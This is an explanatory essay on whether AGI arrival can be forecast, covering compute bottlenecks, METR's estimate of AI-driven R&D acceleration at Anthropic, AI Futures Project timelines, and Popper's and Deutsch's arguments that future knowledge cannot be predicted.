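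The main dispute is over the compute that researchers need for experiments, which the model leaves out. Most ideas for improving AI fail, and researchers usually find out which ones by training an AI system. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased but compute for experiments did not, assuming the two start out equally important.

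| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times as fast | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | no limit |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounts for how large the leading AI models have become. The reasoning behind the second is that a result from a tiny AI model may not hold for an enormous one, so useful experiments need more compute as the leading AI models grow. The data cover only four companies over ten years, and they don't show which of the two economic models is right.

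Besides experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, inference compute, training compute and data as possible constraints. Any of them could weaken the loop even if r is well above 1.

### A measurement at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

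Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

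Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could interpret the data as a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

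*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in AI development. A forecast based only on the compute trend would therefore have missed the acceleration. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

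Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an economist would need to fit Jones's equation. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of them. Lorica (2026) accepts these limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* but still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

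Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's estimate to infer how much researchers' labour has increased. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so if compute previously supplied between a third and a half of progress, algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four- to ninefold allowing for some uncertainty in the starting figure. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimated an increase of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

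Her result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5, by the table above, no amount of labour could more than double algorithmic progress, and a speed-up of 2.5 would be impossible. So if METR's central estimate is right and AI is the main cause, a shortage of compute for experiments can't be limiting researchers that severely. But at the bottom of METR's range, algorithmic progress needs to be only about 1.5 times as fast, and three times the labour would be enough even if σ were 0.5. METR's measurement is too imprecise to settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu left open.

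Other evidence on labour supports the same conclusion, but with smaller numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, but Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that labour had actually sped up only about 1.55-fold, and that a fourfold speed-up would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's assumptions give 1.5 to 1.7 for the same fourfold increase. The two calculations therefore agree fairly well about how a speed-up of labour affects AI progress, but they are not independent, because Ryan Greenblatt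 of Redwood helped with Cotra's.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project uses this sort of reasoning to forecast dates. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, though many readers took it as the expected date. Their medians were later because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of late dates and hardly any room for early ones.

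In December 2025 the group replaced the simpler models behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model. In the new model, roughly, human researchers, AI coders and compute for experiments produce software progress, with diminishing returns as in Jones's equation. Software progress and larger training runs both raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding. After automating coding, AI must acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher's research taste, what happens next depends on whether that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

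Most of the parameters are informed guesses, and the forecast dates are sensitive to some of them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in its own model. One parameter in the AI Futures Model determines whether each doubling of AI's time horizon on coding tasks is easier than the last, and changing it could move the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

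The table shows how the median AGI forecasts of two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have changed. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the April 2026 update.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
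|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The later dates in 2025 came partly from better modelling and partly from events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75 percent. They had expected the best model to score 85 percent on a software benchmark by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast.

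In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project had shortened its estimate of the doubling time of AI's coding time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

By August the group was less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore favours coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, thought that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

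Less than three months later, METR published its estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. All the forecasters now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

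Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates in several ways. Extending recent trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also ran the old model, kept only the runs that reproduced METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. The second method deserves less trust than its precision suggests, because it relies on runs that they had thought very unlikely three months earlier. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, and call their analysis of it highly preliminary. Several of the methods also rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent sources.

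### Does counting ideas leave out what is new?

A critic can object that the approach assumes what it needs to prove. An equation with A in it treats ideas as a quantity, as if general relativity and a better drill bit differed only in amount. If a new idea can be unlike anything before it, past discoveries are not a sample from which to estimate future ones, and there is no reason to expect δ, λ and φ to remain constant.

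Economists reply that they measure the effects of ideas rather than counting the ideas themselves. An idea enters Bloom and colleagues' data only through its effect on transistor counts, crop yields or economic output. They claim that such outputs change fairly regularly with research effort, and other people can check this claim. Moore's law held for four decades, although each step needed inventions that nobody in 1971 could have described. Overall progress was still regular because it combined so many new ideas.

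This is a good reply for outputs that many people improve in many ways. It doesn't cover the breakthroughs that Cotra distinguished from incremental progress, because the total can keep rising for years without one. Similarly, a count of transistors per chip would not reflect the invention of a new kind of computer. A forecast of the rate also gives a rough date for AGI if AGI lies further along the curve that METR measured, but not if AGI depends on a missing idea.

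More searchers should still help find such an idea, if it is within their reach. Doubling the number of people in Price's orchard cuts the number of untouched apples from 368 to 135. But nearly all the extra searchers in the forecasts for 2027 are AI systems, and someone who thinks that AI systems can't create new explanations won't count them as searchers for such an idea.

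## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper's argument would apply to any undiscovered idea, no matter who or what was searching for it. His target was historicism rather than technology. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he used that name for the belief that social science should predict the course of history and can do so by discovering history's laws or trends. His main example was Marxism, which he had believed for a time as a young man. If science could show that socialism had to come, everyone seemed to have a duty to help it along, and anyone who resisted shared the blame for the violence their resistance added.

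### The five steps

According to naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface he announced that he had since refuted it. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, quotes the refutation in full. In slightly simpler words, it goes:

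1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the main aim of historicism is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

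The first step of Popper's argument is hard to deny. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and a limited food supply would lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, naimisha_forest points out, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery. Popper found this reasoning convincing but admitted that it wasn't a proof.

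Popper limited the third step by adding that his argument rules out predicting events only so far as new knowledge may influence them. For example, the number of people who will turn 70 in 2050 depends only a little on new knowledge, through medicine, but the jobs they will have done depend on it a great deal.

### The proof behind the second step

Popper worked out the proof in a two-part article, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950), and in *The Open Universe*, which he wrote mostly in the 1950s and published in 1982. He credited the technique to the computer scientist Alan Turing, who had told him about it around 1950.

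Popper was arguing more broadly against determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes everything that will happen. In an interview for Scientific American's *The Paradox of Karl Popper*, he called it ridiculous to suppose that knowing enough physics and chemistry would let someone predict what Mozart will write tomorrow. For the proof, though, he granted that the world is deterministic and that the predictor is a machine that knows the laws of physics and never makes a mistake. A simplified version of the proof follows.

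1. The predictor is a physical thing. It receives a question, works on it and writes down an answer.
2. This takes time. If the question arrives at noon, the answer comes after noon.
3. We ask the machine at noon what results it will have written down by one o'clock. To answer, it must work out its own operations over the next hour, including the ones it uses to answer us.
4. If it does this by going through all those operations, it finishes at one o'clock at the earliest, which is too late for a prediction.
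5. If it finds a shortcut and has the answer at half past twelve, then it already has the result at half past twelve. It has made the discovery early, and we can ask again what it will discover next.
6. A second machine of the same design, with the same information, finishes no sooner than the first. A faster machine could predict the slower one, but then nothing predicts the faster machine. If we count the two as a single predictor, the argument applies to the pair.

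A machine adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time illustrates the fifth step. Halfway through, it finds that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, and uses this formula to get 500,000,500,000. It has correctly predicted the result of its slow addition, but only by computing the sum another way.

Popper also argued in his 1950 article that a machine cannot predict itself exactly, because it would need an up-to-date description of itself, including the part that stores the description. Every update changes the machine, so the description needs another update. Popper compared this to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a computer program can contain a complete copy of its own text. The difficulty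 is in keeping a full record of everything the machine is doing while it runs.

Another of the 1950 arguments used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent, sufficiently strong mathematical system cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a computer couldn't predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. An engineer could get round this by making the computer return an error message whenever it received such a question, which would make its response very easy to predict.

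Donald MacKay, Michael Scriven and others found a simpler version of the argument in the 1960s. A predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to predict which number a second machine will print. The second machine reads the slip and prints the other number, so the prediction is always wrong, no matter how much the predictor knows or how fast it works. The second machine can be a very simple circuit, so the result doesn't depend on free will or anything else unique to people.

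This kind of paradox doesn't show that scientific determinism contradicts itself, although Izolda Takács concludes that it does. An observer who kept the answer secret could work out that the predictor will write 0 and the second machine will print 1. Everything that happens may be fixed in advance even though nobody inside the system can predict all of it.

The proof also establishes less than Popper's second step seems to need. It shows that every predictor will get some future results wrong or get them too late, but not that a predictor can never foresee any of its results. A machine that always prints 0 can foresee all of them. Similarly, by Turing's theorem, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, though for a great many programs the answer is obvious. So the proof by itself doesn't establish whether the discoveries that matter to history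 are among the unpredictable ones. To show that they are, Popper still needs the short argument that to have an idea in advance is to have it already.

### Society as the predictor

Popper applied the proof to groups of predictors as well as single ones. He treated a whole society as one predictor whose results are everything its members find out, and concluded that "no society can predict, scientifically, its own future states of knowledge" (quoted in Understanding Society, 2009).

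Popper's proof does not rule out one member of a society predicting what another will discover, if someone already has the idea. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of encryption that GCHQ kept secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method in 1977, and it became known as RSA. A colleague of Cocks who knew the method could have predicted in 1974 roughly what they would invent.

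A more advanced civilisation could likewise predict the content of all our future science, as long as it didn't share its predictions with us. AI forecasters are part of the society whose discoveries they forecast, so this exception helps them only when they know secrets. For example, an employee of one AI company may be able to predict what a rival will discover next year, but the rest of us couldn't do so until the employee told us.

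### Trends and laws

Popper also distinguished trends from laws of nature, a point that bears more directly on compute forecasts. A law describes what always happens under given conditions, while a trend is only a historical fact, such as a rise in a country's population between two dates. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, Popper argued that even the most careful observation of a single caterpillar would not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Biologists can predict this because they have seen what happened to other caterpillars, but we have only one human history.

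Popper accepted that people can often explain a trend. For example, a population grows while births and immigration exceed deaths and emigration. But such a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so a forecaster has to ask what could change those conditions. Popper considered failing to ask this the central mistake of historicism. He thought historicists were so attached to their favourite trends that they couldn't imagine conditions under which the trends would stop.

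Jordan (1963) drew the same distinction in *Philosophy and Ideology*, where a forecast extends a trend on the assumption that conditions stay the same. Conditions are more likely to change the further ahead the forecast reaches. Jordan attributed the unreliability of such forecasts to our ignorance of the conditions on which a trend depends.

Masrani uses Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the effects of our actions on the very distant future. Astronomers can use the law of gravity to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but predictions of superintelligence rely on trends, which can stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

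Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that forecasts of climate change and of AI differ only in degree, since both extend current trends. He said climate forecasters also have to guess at future batteries, carbon capture and government policy, all of which depend on things people will learn, yet nobody concludes from this uncertainty that we should do nothing about the climate. Masrani replied that the two differ in kind, because climate scientists use physical laws such as those behind the greenhouse effect.

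Daniel has the stronger argument on one point. We can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much carbon dioxide people will emit. A forecast for 2100 therefore combines laws with trends, and a new idea could break the trends. AI forecasters similarly combine scaling laws with trends.

But the difference in degree is very large. Scientists have been able to explain the greenhouse effect for more than 150 years. Scaling laws rest on a few hundred training runs, and researchers have not agreed on an explanation for their exponents. Masrani's point about trends is therefore still a good reason to trust a climate forecast much further into the future than an AI forecast.

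In a 1948 lecture, Popper said that even when a law is known, long-range forecasts work only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, as the solar system nearly is. Modern society is obviously not such a system.

A forecaster who says that compute will keep growing as long as supplies of money, chips, electricity and data last has stated the conditions for the trend, as Popper asked, and other people can check each one. Algorithmic progress is harder because nobody can inspect the supply of good ideas as they could a chip factory's order book.

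### The forecasts Popper allowed

Popper accepted predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and he thought social scientists should use them to test their theories. One of his examples was that a government cannot introduce tariffs on farm products and simultaneously reduce the cost of living. McDonough gives the example of an economist who predicts growth of 2 to 3 percent over the next year if a government makes particular tax cuts. The same economist could say very little about the economy in 50 years.

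Popper's followers disagree about how far this permission extends. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani was willing to judge Javier Milei's economic policies in Argentina after four years by comparing their results with what people had expected, as Popper recommended. Brett Hall denied that anyone could know what results to expect from such policies. Hall's position would rule out much of what Popper explicitly allowed, including most tests of economic theories.

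Publishing a forecast can also change the events it predicts, which Popper called the Oedipus effect. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to avoid a revolution. In technology, a forecast may instead help bring about what it predicts. Chip companies planned their research to meet the target set by Moore's law, which probably helped to keep it true. Widely read forecasts of AGI could attract investment that brings it closer, or frighten governments into delaying it.

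### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) that does not rely on machines. In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the hub and the spokes, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because describing it amounted to inventing it.

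MacIntyre meant this argument to apply to inventions that require a radically new concept, and he didn't think it made society unpredictable in general. He noted that people can rely on statistical regularities without understanding their causes, as when they expect more colds in winter. The rate of invention could be such a regularity, so his argument doesn't rule out forecasting it.

Popper's argument also leaves room for some date forecasts. Describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it, but this isn't true of every invention. David Gordon mentions in *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire) that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. They could say that it would show moving pictures of distant events, which was enough to have the concept and guess at a date.

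In this respect AGI is more like television than like the wheel. People can list what they want such a system to do and recognise one when they see it, though they may disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. MacIntyre's argument therefore doesn't show that forecasting AGI's date is impossible. But being able to describe a machine doesn't show how many ideas we still need to build it, since we can also describe machines that are impossible to build, such as one that runs forever without fuel.

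### Is the second step true only by definition?

Gordon accepts that we can't now know what we don't yet know, but he thinks Popper's second step establishes only this. He compares Popper to a professor who warns students that they won't know the answers to some questions in a multiple-choice exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't show that people in the future will know anything that we don't. If we correctly predicted one of their beliefs, it would not count as future knowledge.

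Gordon's criticism of the logic is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument less than he suggests, because Popper claimed that *if* human knowledge grows, we can't anticipate what we shall know only tomorrow. We expect knowledge to grow because of experience, and Gordon himself would bet that history will depend on things we don't know now. So Popper has a strong empirical argument that includes a logical step, although he presented it as a refutation "for strictly logical reasons".

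Gordon's second objection, which is more damaging to the third step, is that we may be able to predict some important events even if we can't predict them all. Marxists could be right about the end of capitalism without knowing anything about the next century's physics. To rule out their prediction, Popper would have to show that some new idea could prevent the event they predict. He can usually make this plausible, as with Malthus, but only case by case.

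Professional philosophers also disagree about the argument. Peter Urbach attacked it in a 1978 article titled "Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?" Eerik Lagerspetz reconstructed and defended it in the journal *Synthese* in 2004, but concluded that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism itself. His conclusion is understandable, because the first step is a general claim about what drives history, and Popper needs that claim to remain true in the future.

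### Probabilities

Popper's proof concerns predictors that give a definite answer, whereas most forecasters of AI give probabilities. In the EA Forum discussion, a commenter objected that we can predict future knowledge with probabilities. For example, someone about to flip a coin has a 50 percent chance of knowing in a minute that it landed heads. The reply was that this predicts only that the person will know something, not what they will know. But the odds do give information about what they will know. If the coin were known to land heads 90 percent of the time, the forecast of what they will learn would be different.

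A predictor that gives probabilities can partly escape the problem of the machine that always does the opposite. Suppose the predictor must state the probability that the machine will print 1, and the machine prints 1 only if that probability is below 50 percent. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 90 percent gets an error of 0.81, while a forecast of 50 percent gets 0.25 whatever the machine prints. The predictor can therefore avoid a large error, but only by giving a forecast no better than a coin toss.

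Ideas that nobody has had yet pose a harder problem, because a forecaster must be able to list the possible outcomes to divide probability among them. A scholar in the year 1200 could not have given the internet any probability, because the idea was not available. The scholar could have set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", as modern forecasters often do. This is sensible, but we learn nothing from it about what the unknown thing will do, and it is hard to justify setting the figure at 10 percent rather than 40.

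In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) describes a trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how sure of it we can be. We can be quite sure that a tree is 25 feet tall, give or take five, but absolutely certain only of something much vaguer, such as that it is between an inch and 100 yards tall. Forecasts of science also become more secure as they become less detailed. Rescher sees no difficulty in principle in predicting *that* scientists will make a particular discovery, but thinks no one can know its nature until they do. He also thinks the most important discoveries tend to be the least predictable.

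### A search with a predictable end

There are cases in which we can forecast the date of a discovery very accurately while knowing nothing about its content. Suppose that someone has locked a file with a key made of 40 binary digits. There are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a billion keys a second will have tried them all after

2⁴⁰ / 10⁹ ≈ 1,100 seconds,

or a little over 18 minutes. If every key is equally likely, the search will take about nine minutes on average, and there is a 27 percent chance that it will succeed in the first five. Nobody can say in advance which key will work.

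Growth in computing power even lets us predict when searches that are impossible today will become possible. If the keys had 80 digits instead of 40, the same computer would need about 38 million years to search them all. But if computing power grew 4.5-fold a year, that search would take only 18 minutes on a computer built about 18 years from now.

We can predict some of the consequences as well. If the file contains a company's accounts, whoever runs the search will be able to read them within the hour. Here new knowledge influences events that we can still predict, so Popper's third step doesn't hold for every kind of new knowledge. This doesn't refute his proof, because nobody had the key before the computer found it.

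A follower of Popper would reply that science differs from this key search. We could forecast the date because we knew beforehand that the right key was on the list, how long the list was, how long each trial took, and how to recognise success. Scientists looking for a new theory usually have no list, so they can't count the candidates. They also don't know how long a trial will take, since testing an idea may take an afternoon or require an instrument that nobody has invented. Rescher makes a similar comparison with oil. Geologists can estimate how much oil is left to find because they know the size of the earth, but nobody knows how much remains to be discovered in science.

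Astronomy has an example of each situation. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position on the first night they looked. Mercury was also straying, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another planet, later called Vulcan, and astronomers searched for it for decades. They could have estimated how long it would take to search the whole region near the sun, but that estimate would have been useless for predicting when the problem would be solved. The solution was Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, which was not among the possibilities they were searching.

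Mathematics falls between codebreaking and physics. If mathematicians write a proof in a formal language, a computer can check it, so they have a reliable way to recognise success. They can also count the candidates up to any given length. But a language with 50 symbols has about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and most interesting proofs are far longer than that. No conceivable growth in computing power would make it possible to try them all. Mathematicians succeed by finding ideas that let them skip nearly all the candidates, and a forecaster would have to know how long it will take to find those ideas. New ideas can also speed up codebreaking. A cryptographer who discovers a flaw in the encryption may open the file in a second, so the 18 minutes was only an upper limit.

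Cotra's forecast of transformative AI treats the problem somewhat like a search through a list of possible solutions, and her distribution over the compute required is a guess at the list's length. A Popperian would say that the solution may not be on her list, just as the explanation of Mercury's orbit was not an undiscovered planet.

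## Deutsch's argument that creativity cannot be extrapolated

Popper argued that nobody can know the content of a new idea in advance. David Deutsch agrees, and adds that an event that depends on new ideas has no knowable probability. He claims that AGI is such an event, because building it will take an idea nobody has had yet. He made the general case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of reader's notes, quotes the book at length. He applied the argument to AI in a 2012 essay for Aeon, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version.

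### Explanations and universal explainers

Deutsch thinks all progress comes from looking for good explanations. An explanation is an account of what is there and why it behaves as it does, and a good one is hard to change while still explaining what it is meant to explain. His usual example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth would explain winter just as well with other gods and other motives. The modern explanation is that the Earth spins on a tilted axis, and its details can't be replaced so easily. It also implies that Australia has summer in December, which the myth doesn't predict.

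Theories of this kind can even predict things that nobody has observed. In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) contrasted these theories with the AI systems of the time, which still struggled outside their training data.

A rule that only fits data can fail without warning. Deutsch saw calendars on thousands of days, and the year always began with 19 until one day it began with 20. He wasn't surprised, because he knew how people number years. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the Aeon essay, objected that this discredits only naive statistics. A program given every year from 1900 to 1999 could infer how the digits count up, and would include 2000 among its likely next dates. The commenter is right about calendars, but Deutsch is asking how anyone gets a theory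 that isn't already implicit in the record. His answer, taken from Popper, is that people guess (conjecture) and then look for faults in the guess (criticism). Observation helps them choose between guesses they have already made.

Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers, meaning that they can create any explanation that can be created. He gave his reasons in *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a brain is a general-purpose computer, so only its speed and memory limit which programs it can run, and technology can extend both. He concluded that an AGI would have no thoughts that people couldn't also have. The part about hardware is standard computer science, but a universal computer doesn't necessarily run a program that can create explanations. Deutsch himself likes to point out that the chip in his washing machine is a universal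 computer, though it only runs a program for washing clothes. He says much less to support the claim that the program in our brains is universal.

Deutsch also thinks creativity arrives all at once, as the ability to represent every number did. People could extend Roman numerals by inventing symbols for larger numbers, but there was always a largest symbol. Ten digits can represent every number if a digit's value depends on its position. If creativity requires a similar jump, rising test scores don't show how close anyone is to it, just as ever larger Roman numerals didn't show how close anyone was to thinking of place value. The scores don't show that the jump is far off either, because he says such jumps tend to happen to systems that people have been improving gradually.

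### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. In Walker's interview, he gave an example of good reasoning from Jules Verne's novel about Captain Nemo's submarine. When Verne wrote it, around 1870, nobody knew whether Antarctica was land or frozen sea. Verne argued that there must be a southern continent because icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and there are far more icebergs in the far south than in the far north.

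Deutsch argues that Thomas Malthus slipped from guesswork into prophecy. Malthus assumed that population would double every 25 years while food production rose by the same fixed amount in each of those periods. After 200 years there would be 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. He mistook his ignorance of what farmers would later learn for a real difference between the power of population and the power of production. Compute forecasters avoid this mistake by including a growth rate for new methods, but Deutsch would say they can't know that rate.

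The physicist Albert Michelson made a similar error in 1894, when he announced that scientists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws of physics and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum theory supplanted them within about 30 years. Deutsch points out that Michelson had never thought of the expansion of the universe, so he could not even have judged it unlikely.

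Deutsch's other example concerns energy. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know how to get useful energy from it. If an oracle had told the forecaster that nuclear power was coming, the forecaster might have concluded that carbon dioxide would never build up in the atmosphere, since people would need much less coal and oil. That would have been wrong too, because the environmental movement, which nobody in 1900 could foresee, turned many people against nuclear power. Knowing about one future discovery doesn't help much if the outcome also depends on others.

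Deutsch is not always this strict. He praised a book from around 1970 which argued that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. It lasted until 1991, but Deutsch credits the book with explaining why the system couldn't go on. New ideas could have affected that outcome too. If a good explanation can justify a rough date for the end of a superpower, then not all forecasts of social events are prophecy. Explaining why something can't last may be easier than predicting when somebody will discover something new.

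### Applying the argument to AI

Put in steps, the argument about AI runs as follows.

1. AGI is possible. Brains are physical objects, and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object as closely as we like.
2. An AGI must be able to create new explanations, since that is what distinguishes people from other things that process information.
3. Nobody knows how people do this. Deutsch's test is that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it.
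4. More compute makes a program faster, but doesn't supply the missing theory.
5. AGI is therefore waiting for a new idea, and nobody can predict when someone will have it.
6. So trends in compute cannot tell us when AGI will arrive.

Most AI forecasters accept the first step, and Cotra's use of the brain as a benchmark relies on something like it. Deutsch's argument depends mostly on the fourth. He wrote in the Aeon essay that improving programs at their present tasks won't produce AGI, "no matter by how much", as quoted in ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) singles out his comparison between hoping to build AGI without understanding it and hoping that skyscrapers will learn to fly if we build them tall enough.

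This is true of a fixed program. But neural network developers choose a design and an objective instead of writing the final program themselves, and training searches for weights that do well on that objective. With more compute, the search can find a different program, including one that nobody understands.

Deutsch answers that such a search needs a test of success, and that creativity has none. Suppose programmers want a program to explain dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together. If they specify which explanations would be acceptable, they have already done the work themselves. Deutsch (2019), *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, concludes that training a program to meet a testable objective "will have to be dropped". He still holds that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, and he said so when OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a test to him, according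 to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that a program could generate hypotheses and check them against the astronomical data without a list of answers. Another pointed out that trying every possible hypothesis would take far too long. The first commenter has found a gap in Deutsch's argument, because people can often recognise a solution that they couldn't have specified. But fitting the data isn't enough to make an explanation good, since the myth that Demeter's grief causes winter also fits the data on winters in Greece.

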